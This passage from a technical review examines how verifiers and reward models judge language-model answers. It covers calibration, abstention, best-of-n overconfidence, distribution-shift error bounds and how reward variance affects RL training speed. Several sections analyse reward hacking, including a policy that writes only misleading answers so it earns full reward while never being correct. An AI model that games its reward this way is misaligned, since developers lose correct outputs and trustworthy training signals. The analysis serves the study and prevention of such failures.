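Calibrated scores let a developer set an acceptance threshold based on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and giving no answer scores 0. Accepting an answer then gains points on average if its probability of being correct is above L / (1 + L). The threshold is 0.5 if a mistake loses 1 point and 0.8 if it loses 4. If the scores aren't calibrated, the developer can find a threshold by testing on labelled answers, but may need to repeat the test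 when the policy or the mix of problems changes.

Korman tested early stopping with a score that averaged the log-likelihood per token of the policy's reasoning, which is not a probability. Sampling stopped at the first answer to score above a threshold. The comparison rule stopped when the most common answer led every other by a set number of votes. Korman varied the threshold and the required lead to compare the rules at the same average number of samples, again using only problems with both right and wrong answers.

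| Average samples | Countdown, verifier | Countdown, vote lead | GSM8K, verifier | GSM8K, vote lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 76.7% | 60.6% | 74.7% | 69.4% |
| About 4 | 96.2% | 66.7% | 75.2% | 74.6% |
| About 8 | 96.8% | 74.0% | 76.2% | 75.6% |
| About 32 | 96.9% | 75.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |

On Countdown, the verifier came within a point of its 32-sample accuracy with only about four samples. On GSM8K, it had a clear advantage only at about two samples. A verifier can accept the first answer, whereas building a lead of several votes takes at least that many samples.

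Kim and colleagues also stopped the policy before it had finished its answers. Each time the policy wrote "Wait" in one of 64 parallel attempts, they prompted it for an answer based on its reasoning so far. All the attempts stopped once any of these answers scored above a threshold. On MATH, the multi-sequence verifier needed less than half as many tokens to match the highest accuracy of the single-answer verifiers. On Omni-MATH, it had no consistent lead.

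Both experiments tried a range of thresholds. Squaring positive scores and their thresholds would leave every decision unchanged, so the results measure how well the scores order answers across problems and stages of sampling, not whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the answer is correct. They do not show how well a developer would do by setting the threshold in advance from the scores' stated meaning.

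### Dividing samples and abstaining

Dividing samples between problems requires estimates of the actual success probabilities, because the order of the problems doesn't determine the best split. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, one more sample after n others raises the chance of having at least one correct answer by p(1 − p)ⁿ. For a problem with a 50% success rate, the first four samples add 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 percentage points. For one with a 10% success rate, the first adds 10 points, so the best split of four samples is three for the easier problem and one for the harder. If the estimate for the harder problem were 5%, all four would go to the easier one, even though the order of the problems would be the same.

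A simpler rule needs only a confidence threshold. Sareen and colleagues raised the policy's answer limit from 1,024 tokens to 2,048 and then 4,096, stopping when the verifier's confidence in the winner of the weighted vote reached the threshold. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily with average answer length.

Abstaining requires an estimate of whether the selected answer is correct. Yang and colleagues had their verifier write 16 critiques of each of 16 answers, and scored each answer by the share of critiques that judged it correct. After a weighted vote, the system averaged the scores of the answers that gave the winning result and abstained if the average was below 0.20. Their "honesty score" gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and they report the average multiplied by 100.

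A system that answers every question has an honesty score 100 less than twice its percentage accuracy, so the published figures can show how much abstaining added to the score. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on five maths test sets.

| Verifier | Voting accuracy | Honesty score if it always answers | Honesty score with abstention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 55.8% | 11.6 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
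| Skywork | 57.3% | 14.6 | 17.6 | 3.0 |
| Critique-trained, before RL | 55.5% | 11.0 | 20.5 | 9.5 |
| Critique-trained, after RL | 58.2% | 16.4 | 32.7 | 16.3 |

The final critique-trained verifier was only 0.9 points more accurate than Skywork at voting, but its honesty score was 15.1 points higher. Before RL, the verifier was worse than Skywork at voting but still had the higher honesty score. Voting accuracy therefore poorly predicts how well a verifier identifies questions to leave unanswered.

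Using the same 0.20 threshold for every verifier makes the comparison less fair, because a verifier with generally higher scores will rarely abstain even if it ranks questions well. With calibrated scores, the best threshold for this points system would be 0.5. When Yang and colleagues varied the threshold, their final verifier still outperformed both Skywork and its own pre-RL version, so its advantage does not come only from the choice of 0.20.

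### Combining several verifiers

If one verifier scores from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, the second determines almost every choice when their scores are added. Averaging each answer's rank under the two verifiers avoids this problem but discards the size of the score differences.

Calibrated scores can be combined as probabilities if the developer knows how much the verifiers' errors overlap. Suppose the policy is right 10% of the time on a problem, and two verifiers, each calibrated for that problem, both score an answer 0.4. If their errors are independent, each score multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by six. The first raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:3, and the second raises them to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If the second verifier is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 40%. The developer can't tell these cases apart from calibration alone, because it is a property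 of each verifier separately.

### Scores as rewards

Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by ten, leaves the advantages unchanged. Sareen and colleagues also used leave-one-out PPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Its advantage is

A_i = r_i − (mean reward of the other answers to the same problem).

Multiplying every score by ten makes these advantages ten times larger, which gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A verifier whose scores fall in a narrow range produces small advantages.

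Other transformations change the advantages under both methods, even if they keep the answers in the same order. In the cable problem, the correct answer with a score of 0.60 had a GRPO advantage of −0.24. Replacing all four scores with their logarithms would change its advantage to +0.07. Best-of-4 would still pick the same wrong answer, but training would make this correct answer slightly more likely instead of less likely.

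Calibration over a whole test set does not ensure good rewards either, since the verifier that always gives 0.5 produces only zero advantages.

### Why selected answers have overconfident scores

Even if a verifier's scores are calibrated over all answers, they tend to be too high for the answers that best-of-n selects. Verifier B, for example, has calibrated scores of 0.8 for acceptance and 0.2 for rejection on an equal mix of easy and hard problems. It accepts 74% of answers to easy problems and 26% of answers to hard ones, so with one sample per problem, most of the answers scored 0.8 come from easy problems. With four samples, best-of-n finds an answer scored 0.8 on nearly all the easy problems and 70% of the hard ones. A larger share of the selected answers scored 0.8 then come from hard problems, where answers with that score are usually wrong.

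| Samples per problem | Score of a selected answer that the verifier accepts | Share of these answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 70% |
| Very many | 0.8 | 64% |

A verifier can be calibrated over a test set even if some of its scores are too high and others too low, as long as these errors balance out. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, which favours answers whose scores are too high. Selection would not cause this bias if the scores were calibrated separately for each problem and the answers were independent. Stopping at the first answer that scores above a threshold has the same weakness as best-of-n.

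Kim and colleagues measured the Brier score of the scores verifiers gave to the answers they selected on MATH. Between best-of-4 and best-of-64, it rose by 27% for the probe and 33% for the single-answer version of their verifier, although the probe's selections became more accurate. The Brier score doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, but the increase is consistent with growing overconfidence. The Brier score barely changed for the multi-sequence verifier and fell slightly for the 7-billion-parameter one.

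A developer who wants to report a probability for the selected answer should therefore check calibration on selected answers, using the same number of samples per problem as in deployment. This requires many labelled problems, since each provides only one selected answer. The multi-sequence verifier's ECE for best-of-64 selections ranged from 0.07 to 0.17 across five test sets, and was highest on AMC12, which had only 134 problems. On a set that small, even a perfectly calibrated verifier would have an ECE of about 0.09 by chance if the selected answers were spread evenly over ten bins.

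## How the choice of test responses changes what accuracy measures

A verifier's accuracy, like its calibration, depends on which answers it judges. Its published score is an average over answers written by the test set's models or people, but in reranking and reinforcement learning it judges answers from one policy. If that policy often writes answers that are rare in the test set, the verifier may be much more or much less accurate on them than the published score suggests.

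### How far the error rate can rise

For a given problem, let μ(y) be the probability that the process behind the test set produces answer y, and π(y) the probability that the policy does. Let e(y) be 1 if the verifier judges y wrongly and 0 otherwise. The verifier's error rate on the policy's answers is then

Σ π(y)·e(y) = Σ [π(y)/μ(y)]·μ(y)·e(y) ≤ C · Σ μ(y)·e(y),

where C is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y). Error on the policy's answers is therefore at most C times error on the test set. If C is 5, a verifier with 98% accuracy on the test set is at least 90% accurate on the policy's answers. If the policy can write an answer that the test process never produces, C is infinite and the test accuracy guarantees nothing.

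C grows quickly with answer length because token probabilities multiply. If the policy gives every token of a 200-token answer 1.05 times the probability that the test process does, the policy is about 17,000 times as likely to write that answer.

Best-of-n limits this growth because it can't return an answer more than n times as often as the policy writes it. C is therefore at most n when the test answers come from the policy itself. With a yes/no verifier, best-of-n also matches perfect selection whenever the verifier judges all n answers correctly. The chance of at least one error among them is at most n times the error rate, so with an error rate of 0.1%, best-of-16 is within 1.6 percentage points of perfect selection. Training has no such built-in limit, which may be one reason benchmark accuracy has predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results.

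### 99.9% accuracy and no correct answers

Suppose half the answers in a test set are correct and the verifier accepts every correct one. Its only errors are wrong answers that it accepts because they share a misleading feature, and these make up 0.1% of the test set. The verifier's accuracy is 99.9% and its FPR is 0.2%. A policy that writes only answers with this feature always earns full reward and is never right. If the policy writes these answers in the same proportions as the test set, C is 1,000 and the bound allows a verifier error rate of 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%, which is the actual rate. A random sample of 1,000 test answers would have a 37% chance of including none of these errors, in which case the measured accuracy would be 100%.

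The example shows that such a policy can exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce it. Without a drift penalty, every policy that writes only accepted answers earns the same reward, whether those answers are all right or all wrong. With a drift penalty, the optimal policy keeps accepted answers in their original proportions, as rejection sampling does. If the starting policy wrote answers in the same mix as the test set, 0.2% of the accepted answers would be wrong. On a hard problem where correct answers made up 0.01% of the mix and the misleading ones still made up 0.1%, 91% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

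Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, comparing a learned reward's error on its data distribution with regret, which is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. If the distribution covers every possibility, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but the required error depends on the distribution. For any fixed error above zero, some distributions allow a reward model to have that error and still produce a policy with high regret. They found that similar failures remain possible when training penalizes departures from a starting policy.

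### Average ratios and drift penalties

The largest ratio is a cautious measure because a single rare answer can determine it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, also use the average ratio over the policy's answers, the coverage that Mukherjee and colleagues limited, with the starting policy in the role of the test set. If this average is K, the error rate on the new policy's answers is at most

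√(K × error rate on the starting policy's answers).

For example, suppose 0.1% of a new policy's answers are ones that the starting policy wrote a thousandth as often, and the other probabilities barely change. The largest ratio of new to old probability is 1,000, but the average over the new policy's answers is about 2. If the verifier's error rate was 0.1% on the starting policy's answers, the upper bound on its error rate on the new policy's answers is 100% using the largest ratio and 4.5% using the average.

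Huang and colleagues proved that no selection method can improve on this kind of guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Best-of-n has a weaker guarantee. When the reward model's typical error falls by a factor of 1,000, the worst-case guarantee improves by a factor of 1,000 for the best method but only about 100 for best-of-n, even with the best choice of n. The researchers tested an alternative to best-of-n that limits how strongly selection can favour rare answers. On GSM8K with a preference reward model, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the alternative kept its gains.

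Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee for reinforcement learning. Let r be the correlation between the verifier's reward and true reward on the starting policy's answers. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [gain in the verifier's reward − √((1 − r²)(K − 1))],

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. In the 99.9% example, with the test set's mix of answers as the starting policy, r is 0.998. If a new policy earns full reward with K = 2, it must be right at least 97% of the time. The policy that writes only misleading answers has K = 1,000, and the guarantee then allows true correctness to fall to zero. The same correlation is thus strong evidence about one policy and no protection against the other.

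The quantity K − 1 is called the χ² divergence. For the policy that writes only misleading answers, it is 999, while the KL divergence that developers usually penalize is 6.9, because KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing χ² divergence. They tested both penalties on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as its substitute. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the large model, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. This difference is smaller than the variation between random seeds with the KL penalty, so the experiment is much better evidence for using a penalty than for choosing χ² over KL. The researchers also chose the best penalty strengths by true reward, which a developer may not be able to measure.

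### Testing on the policy's own answers

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found little evidence that a verifier's accuracy is more predictive when the test answers come from the policy it will judge. The researchers had four models write test responses, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the policy they later optimized. The table shows the Spearman correlation between accuracy on each set of responses and the optimization results.

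| Source of test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the policy) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Accuracy on the policy's own responses had the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n. These differences are not much larger than the uncertainties, which are about 0.04 for the sets that the four models wrote.

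The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n when the test paired a middling response with a poor one, and for PPO when it paired a very good response with a middling one. The researchers attribute this to PPO changing the policy more, so that its later responses are better than most of those the starting policy wrote. This fits the bound, which depends on the answers the verifier judges after optimization. A sample from the starting policy represents those answers well for best-of-n with a small n, but may represent them poorly late in training.

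A verifier trained for a different policy can have a related problem. *RewardBench 2* describes mismatched reward models that scored well on the benchmark but gave poor PPO results.

### The type of wrong answer

Changing the kind of wrong answer in a test set can change which verifier looks best, even when the questions and correct answers stay the same. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) tested models that judge whether a statement matches a video. In one task, a shell game, the verifier checks a written account of where a hidden object was after each swap of the cups. It can easily reject an account that starts under the wrong cup by checking the opening frame, but it has to follow the swaps to reject one that starts and ends under the right cups and goes wrong in between. When Qwen3-VL-32B scored accounts without writing out any reasoning, it scored the true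 account higher than one with a wrong start 93.5% of the time. Against accounts that were wrong only in the middle, the figure was 50%, the same as chance.

Their test of verifier selection used 400 natural videos. Each question asked about a detail at the time of some event, such as how visible some jars are when a phone first appears. The verifier had to choose between a true statement ("partly hidden") and a false one. Some false statements denied that the event ever happened, while others kept the event and changed the detail ("fully visible").

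Weng and Huang compared eight verifiers: four models, each judging either directly or after writing out its reasoning. In repeated trials, they chose the most accurate verifier on 320 videos and tested it on the other 80. Selecting by accuracy on event denials always led to InternVL3.5-38B judging directly. Selecting by accuracy on changed details led to Qwen3-VL-32B, judging directly in 70% of the trials and with reasoning in the rest. On changed details in the held-out videos, the verifier selected on event denials was right 54.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for those selected on changed details. Selecting on the wrong kind of error therefore lowered accuracy by 8.88 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 15.3). For event denials, InternVL would have been the better choice by 26 points.

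InternVL's advantage on event denials came largely from something other than watching the video, since it still rejected about two-thirds of them when it received no video. Event denials are also rare in practice. Annotators classified 100 wrong answers that another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave to the same questions. Of these, 73 got a detail wrong, 3 denied the event, and 24 contained some other error.

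The same model then wrote five answers to each question for the verifiers to rerank. A random pick was right about 43% of the time, and a perfect pick would have been right about 72% of the time. The table shows results for direct judging and gives ranges where the correctness of some answers was unknown.

| Verifier | Accuracy on event denials | Accuracy on changed details | Best-of-5 accuracy |
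|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 53.3–53.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 61.1% | 55.6% | 50.5–50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 81.9% | 54.1% | 47.8–48.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 30.6% | 57.5% | 46.5% |

Qwen recovered about 35% of the available gain and InternVL about 17%. The best reranker was therefore the verifier most accurate on changed details, not the one most accurate on event denials. But neither kind of accuracy predicted the order of all four verifiers well, since each had a rank correlation of 0.4 with best-of-5 accuracy. Molmo, for example, came second on changed details but last in reranking. The reranking prompt also differed from the test prompt, which may explain some of the mismatch.

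The size of the selection cost is also uncertain. When the researchers instead split the videos once into two halves of 200, the cost was 4.75 points and not statistically significant. Among the four verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, it was 4.5 points, also not significant.

### Stronger policies and harder problems

A policy's strength affects the kind of mistakes it makes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models verify one another's answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. Stronger policies' answers changed the verifiers' TPR only slightly but raised their FPR a lot. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger policy.

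At an FPR of 83%, the verifier can help very little. On a problem the policy solves half the time, even a TPR of 100% would give a precision of only 55%, compared with 76% at an FPR of 32%. A test set of answers from older, weaker models could therefore make a verifier look useful when it would barely help a current policy. Rule-based answer checkers can also wrongly reject more answers when the policy is stronger.

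Stroebl and colleagues had suggested the opposite for code, that wrong programs from weaker models are more likely to pass the tests. The two findings can both be true because unit tests check only what a program does, whereas a language model reads the solution and can notice contradictions. In the maths experiments, a separate language model found obvious errors, such as self-contradictions, less often in the solutions of stronger policies. Zhou and colleagues concluded that strong policies tend to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

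Grading errors may account for part of the rise in FPR. If the reference grader marks 1% of correct answers wrong, about 8% of the answers marked wrong are actually right for a policy with 90% accuracy, compared with 0.4% for a policy with 30% accuracy. A verifier that correctly accepts these answers appears to make more errors on the stronger policy. Zhou and colleagues used a second grader to reduce such mistakes, and errors on this scale could not explain a rise from 32% to 83%.

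Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers as problems became easier, which raised their TPR, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. One cause is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are checking. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A test set with mostly easy problems will therefore tend to show a higher TPR than the verifier has on hard ones.

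These changes affect how much verification helps. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that were correct on each problem, then averaged over problems, which avoids the distortion from pooling answers across problems. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes. Across whole domains, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of such gaps.

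GPT-4o was clearly better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering answers from weak and medium policies, but its advantage shrank for strong policies because both verifiers missed most of the errors. The advantage also shrank on the easiest and hardest problems. A verifier that is much more accurate than another on one policy's answers can therefore be almost no more useful for a different policy.

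### Verifying answers from the same model family

Lu and colleagues examined whether a verifier does worse on answers that resemble its own. They tested 37 models from seven families on nine sets of problems, including competition maths, Sudoku, logic puzzles, science questions and common-sense questions. For 21 post-trained models, they measured verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the policy's accuracy. On average, the gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families.

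Models that solved more problems were also more accurate verifiers. But they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and they gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker models did. Lu and colleagues suggest that some models already check their work as they write, so a separate check finds less. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models' answers, but in 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

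The comparison between settings partly reflects how strong the policies are. A strong model checking its own answers is checking a strong policy, while the models it checks from other families are weaker on average. This changes verifier gain even if TPR and FPR stay the same. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, the gain is 32 points for a policy with 50% accuracy but only 8 points for one with 90% accuracy. Strong policies' mistakes also seem to be harder to catch, so FPR would rise even if the verifier had no bias towards its own family.

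A further analysis by Lu and colleagues mostly avoids this problem. They measured similarity by how predictable each policy's answers were to each verifier, then subtracted the policy's average over all verifiers. This largely removes differences between policies and leaves differences between verifiers judging the same policy. Greater similarity still went with a higher FPR, both within and between model families. It went with a lower verifier gain when the verifier and policy came from different families, but a very slightly higher gain when they came from the same family. Similarity therefore seems to make wrong answers harder to reject, although the verifiers also differed in ability. The evidence that it reduces usefulness comes only from the comparisons between families.

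Verification also helped more on maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it.

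## Why an accurate verifier can train a policy slowly

Even a verifier that ranks all of a policy's own answers correctly can train that policy slowly. Accuracy depends only on which answers get the higher rewards, while the size of a training update can also depend on how far apart the rewards are. Razin, Wang and colleagues developed this argument for reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

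### Order and spacing

Suppose a policy has two possible answers to a problem, one correct and one wrong, and gives each half the time. One verifier scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.501 and 0.500. Both rank the answers correctly, so best-of-n makes the same choices with either.

Training treats the two verifiers differently. A softmax function turns a number for each answer, its logit, into a probability. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, an answer's logit changes at the rate

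π(y) · (r(y) − average reward),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and r(y) is its reward. For the correct answer, this rate is 0.25 with the first verifier and 0.00025 with the second. With the same step size, the second verifier needs 1,000 times as long to reach any given success rate.

Reward variance measures this spacing. For one problem, it is the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the mean reward, over answers drawn from the policy. It also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn answers. The variance is 0.25 for the first verifier and 0.00000025 for the second. Answers that the policy almost never writes add almost nothing to it, even if their rewards are unusual.

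### The three theorems

The first theorem gives a minimum time, t, for training to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount:

t ≥ C · V^(−1/3).

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training problems. C depends on the required gain, the drift penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the policy's parameters affect its outputs. Low variance makes the gradient small, and Razin and colleagues proved that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly. In the example, the second verifier's variance is a million times smaller, so the minimum time is 100 times longer. The actual time is 1,000 times longer, which is consistent with the bound.

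The theorem shows that low variance makes training slow. Raising the variance lowers the minimum possible training time, but does not necessarily shorten the actual time. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting rewards to raise their variance and cites this theorem as the reason that training should speed up, but the theorem alone does not support that conclusion.

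The second theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with a very inaccurate one. The accurate model ranks all answers correctly, but its rewards fall within such a tiny range that training can take arbitrarily long. The inaccurate model gives a high reward to one good answer and low rewards to all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, its pairwise accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. Training with it still succeeds in a time roughly proportional to 1/π, where π is the starting probability of the good answer. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so one reward model can train a policy slowly and another quickly even when both are equally accurate.

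The third theorem shows that which reward model trains a policy faster can depend on the starting policy. Suppose that answers A and B are both good, and that one reward model rewards only A and another only B. A policy that often writes A but almost never B learns quickly from the first and slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes B but almost never A, even if both policies start with the same expected true reward.

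All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers. The second and third also assume a tabular policy, in which every answer has its own logit. In a language model, an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of similar answers.

### Experiments with a perfectly accurate reward model

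Razin and colleagues tested the argument on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half the prompts.

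| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect, with shrunken rewards | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

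The researchers scaled each reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 across all sampled answers, so each variance in the table is roughly the share of that model's variation within prompts. About three quarters of the variation in the true reward was between prompts, which gives the policy no information about which answer to a prompt is better.

True reward rose much more slowly when the policy was trained with a perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than with less accurate ones. Training used RLOO, which computes leave-one-out advantages and does not divide by the standard deviation. Each run made three passes over 8,284 prompts and was repeated three times.

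For about the first pass, training on one of the imperfect reward models also raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The advantage did not last, and with longer training on an imperfect model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

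The next table gives correlations with the gains after one epoch (half a pass over the prompts). Each row covers the five trained reward models and the perfect one with shrunken rewards. The last column uses an average of reward variance and accuracy.

| Experiment | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in true reward | Accuracy on the policy's answers and gain in true reward | Combined measure and gain in true reward |
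|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of rewards | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different initial fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance predicted gains in the training reward well, but it correlated strongly with gains in true reward only in the main experiment. Even that experiment used just six reward models, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The combined measure did better in every row, as one would expect if a policy needs rewards that are both well separated and mostly right.

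In the main experiment, the five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. Only the artificial model separates variance from accuracy, and its variance was low because it gave almost no signal on half of the prompts. This is a fair demonstration of the theorem, but it doesn't show how often accurate reward models have this problem in practice.

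In a 2026 follow-up from the same group, Shang and colleagues identified another way a wrong reward can train a policy faster than the true one. Suppose a policy writes a poor answer 90% of the time, a mediocre one 9% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The mediocre answer's logit initially grows about four times as fast as the excellent one's, because the policy writes it more often. If the verifier wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer's logit grows. They proved, for simplified policies and a single prompt, that mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Verifiers that give partial credit for maths or code can cause the same problem when the policy writes partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

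### Different policies and public reward models

To test the third theorem, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the first row.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
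| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varied by policy. For example, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best for Llama-3.2-1B but third for Pythia-2.8B. Still, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score was best for four of the six policies, including all three larger ones. Its lead in the last row, however, is within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and always produced the largest gain in its own reward. But it was the least accurate on the policies' answers, and it never produced the largest gain in true reward.

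### Yes/no verifiers

A verifier that returns only 1 or 0 cannot squeeze its rewards together. If it accepts a share q of the policy's answers to a problem, the reward variance is

q(1 − q),

which is highest, at 0.25, when q is 50%, and zero when the verifier accepts everything or nothing. For a perfect verifier, q is the policy's success rate, so low variance means that the problem is too easy or too hard for the policy. In a group of G sampled answers, the chance that all receive the same reward, and so teach the policy nothing, is q^G + (1 − q)^G.

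Developers often avoid these problems by choosing different training data. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop problems with very high or low pass rates, or sample problems in proportion to their reward variance. *MMR1* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this by proving that the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to reward variance. This improvement is in the training reward, which may differ from true correctness.

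A verifier's mistakes can also create variance. For a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, the table compares a perfect verifier with the earlier lenient one, which accepts every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones.

| | Perfect | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 1% | 20.8% |
| Reward variance | 0.010 | 0.165 |
| Groups of 8 answers with identical rewards | 92% | 15% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 100% | 5% |
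| Covariance of reward and correctness | 0.0099 | 0.0079 |

The lenient verifier has 17 times the reward variance, but almost all of it comes from accepting wrong answers. The reward's covariance with correctness measures only the useful part and equals p(1 − p)J, where p is the policy's success rate and J is Youden's J. If an update changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, the success rate initially rises in proportion to this covariance.

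### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO seems to solve the problem of closely spaced rewards because it divides by each group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.501 and 0.500 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. It would also undo the shrinkage in the perfectly accurate reward model that Razin and colleagues constructed, apart from a small constant that implementations add to the denominator. They tested that model with RLOO, so their experiment doesn't show that it would train a policy slowly with GRPO.

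They did repeat the comparison of public reward models with GRPO on the three smallest policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on Llama-3.2-1B, where all four reward models now produced gains between 0.274 and 0.290. These runs sampled only two answers per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalization then keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so the spacing of the scores can't affect the update. RM-Gemma-2B still produced the largest gains in its own reward. Part of the link between variance and gains in the training reward therefore probably comes from the scale of the scores, because a reward model with widely spaced scores records a larger gain for the same change in the policy.

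Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts. When the verifier accepts k of G answers, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). The table shows the effect for groups of eight.

| Answers accepted | Advantages without division (accepted / rejected) | Advantages with division (accepted / rejected) |
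|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +0.38 / −2.65 |

*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) criticizes the extra weight on lopsided groups because evenly split groups contain more information. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division because it takes larger steps on problems where the gradient changes slowly. The paper proves that this speeds up convergence if updates for different problems do not interfere too much.

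The more serious drawback is that division magnifies noise along with the signal. Suppose each score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. On a test set where correct answers would score 0.1 higher than wrong ones without the noise, the verifier ranks almost every pair correctly. If that gap is only 0.001 for the policy's own answers, the verifier ranks just 53% of pairs correctly. Division then turns what would have been tiny updates into full-sized ones that are almost entirely noise. Test-set accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because the test set's correct and wrong answers are too easy to tell apart. If the verifier were just as accurate on the policy's own answers, division would mostly restore a useful signal.

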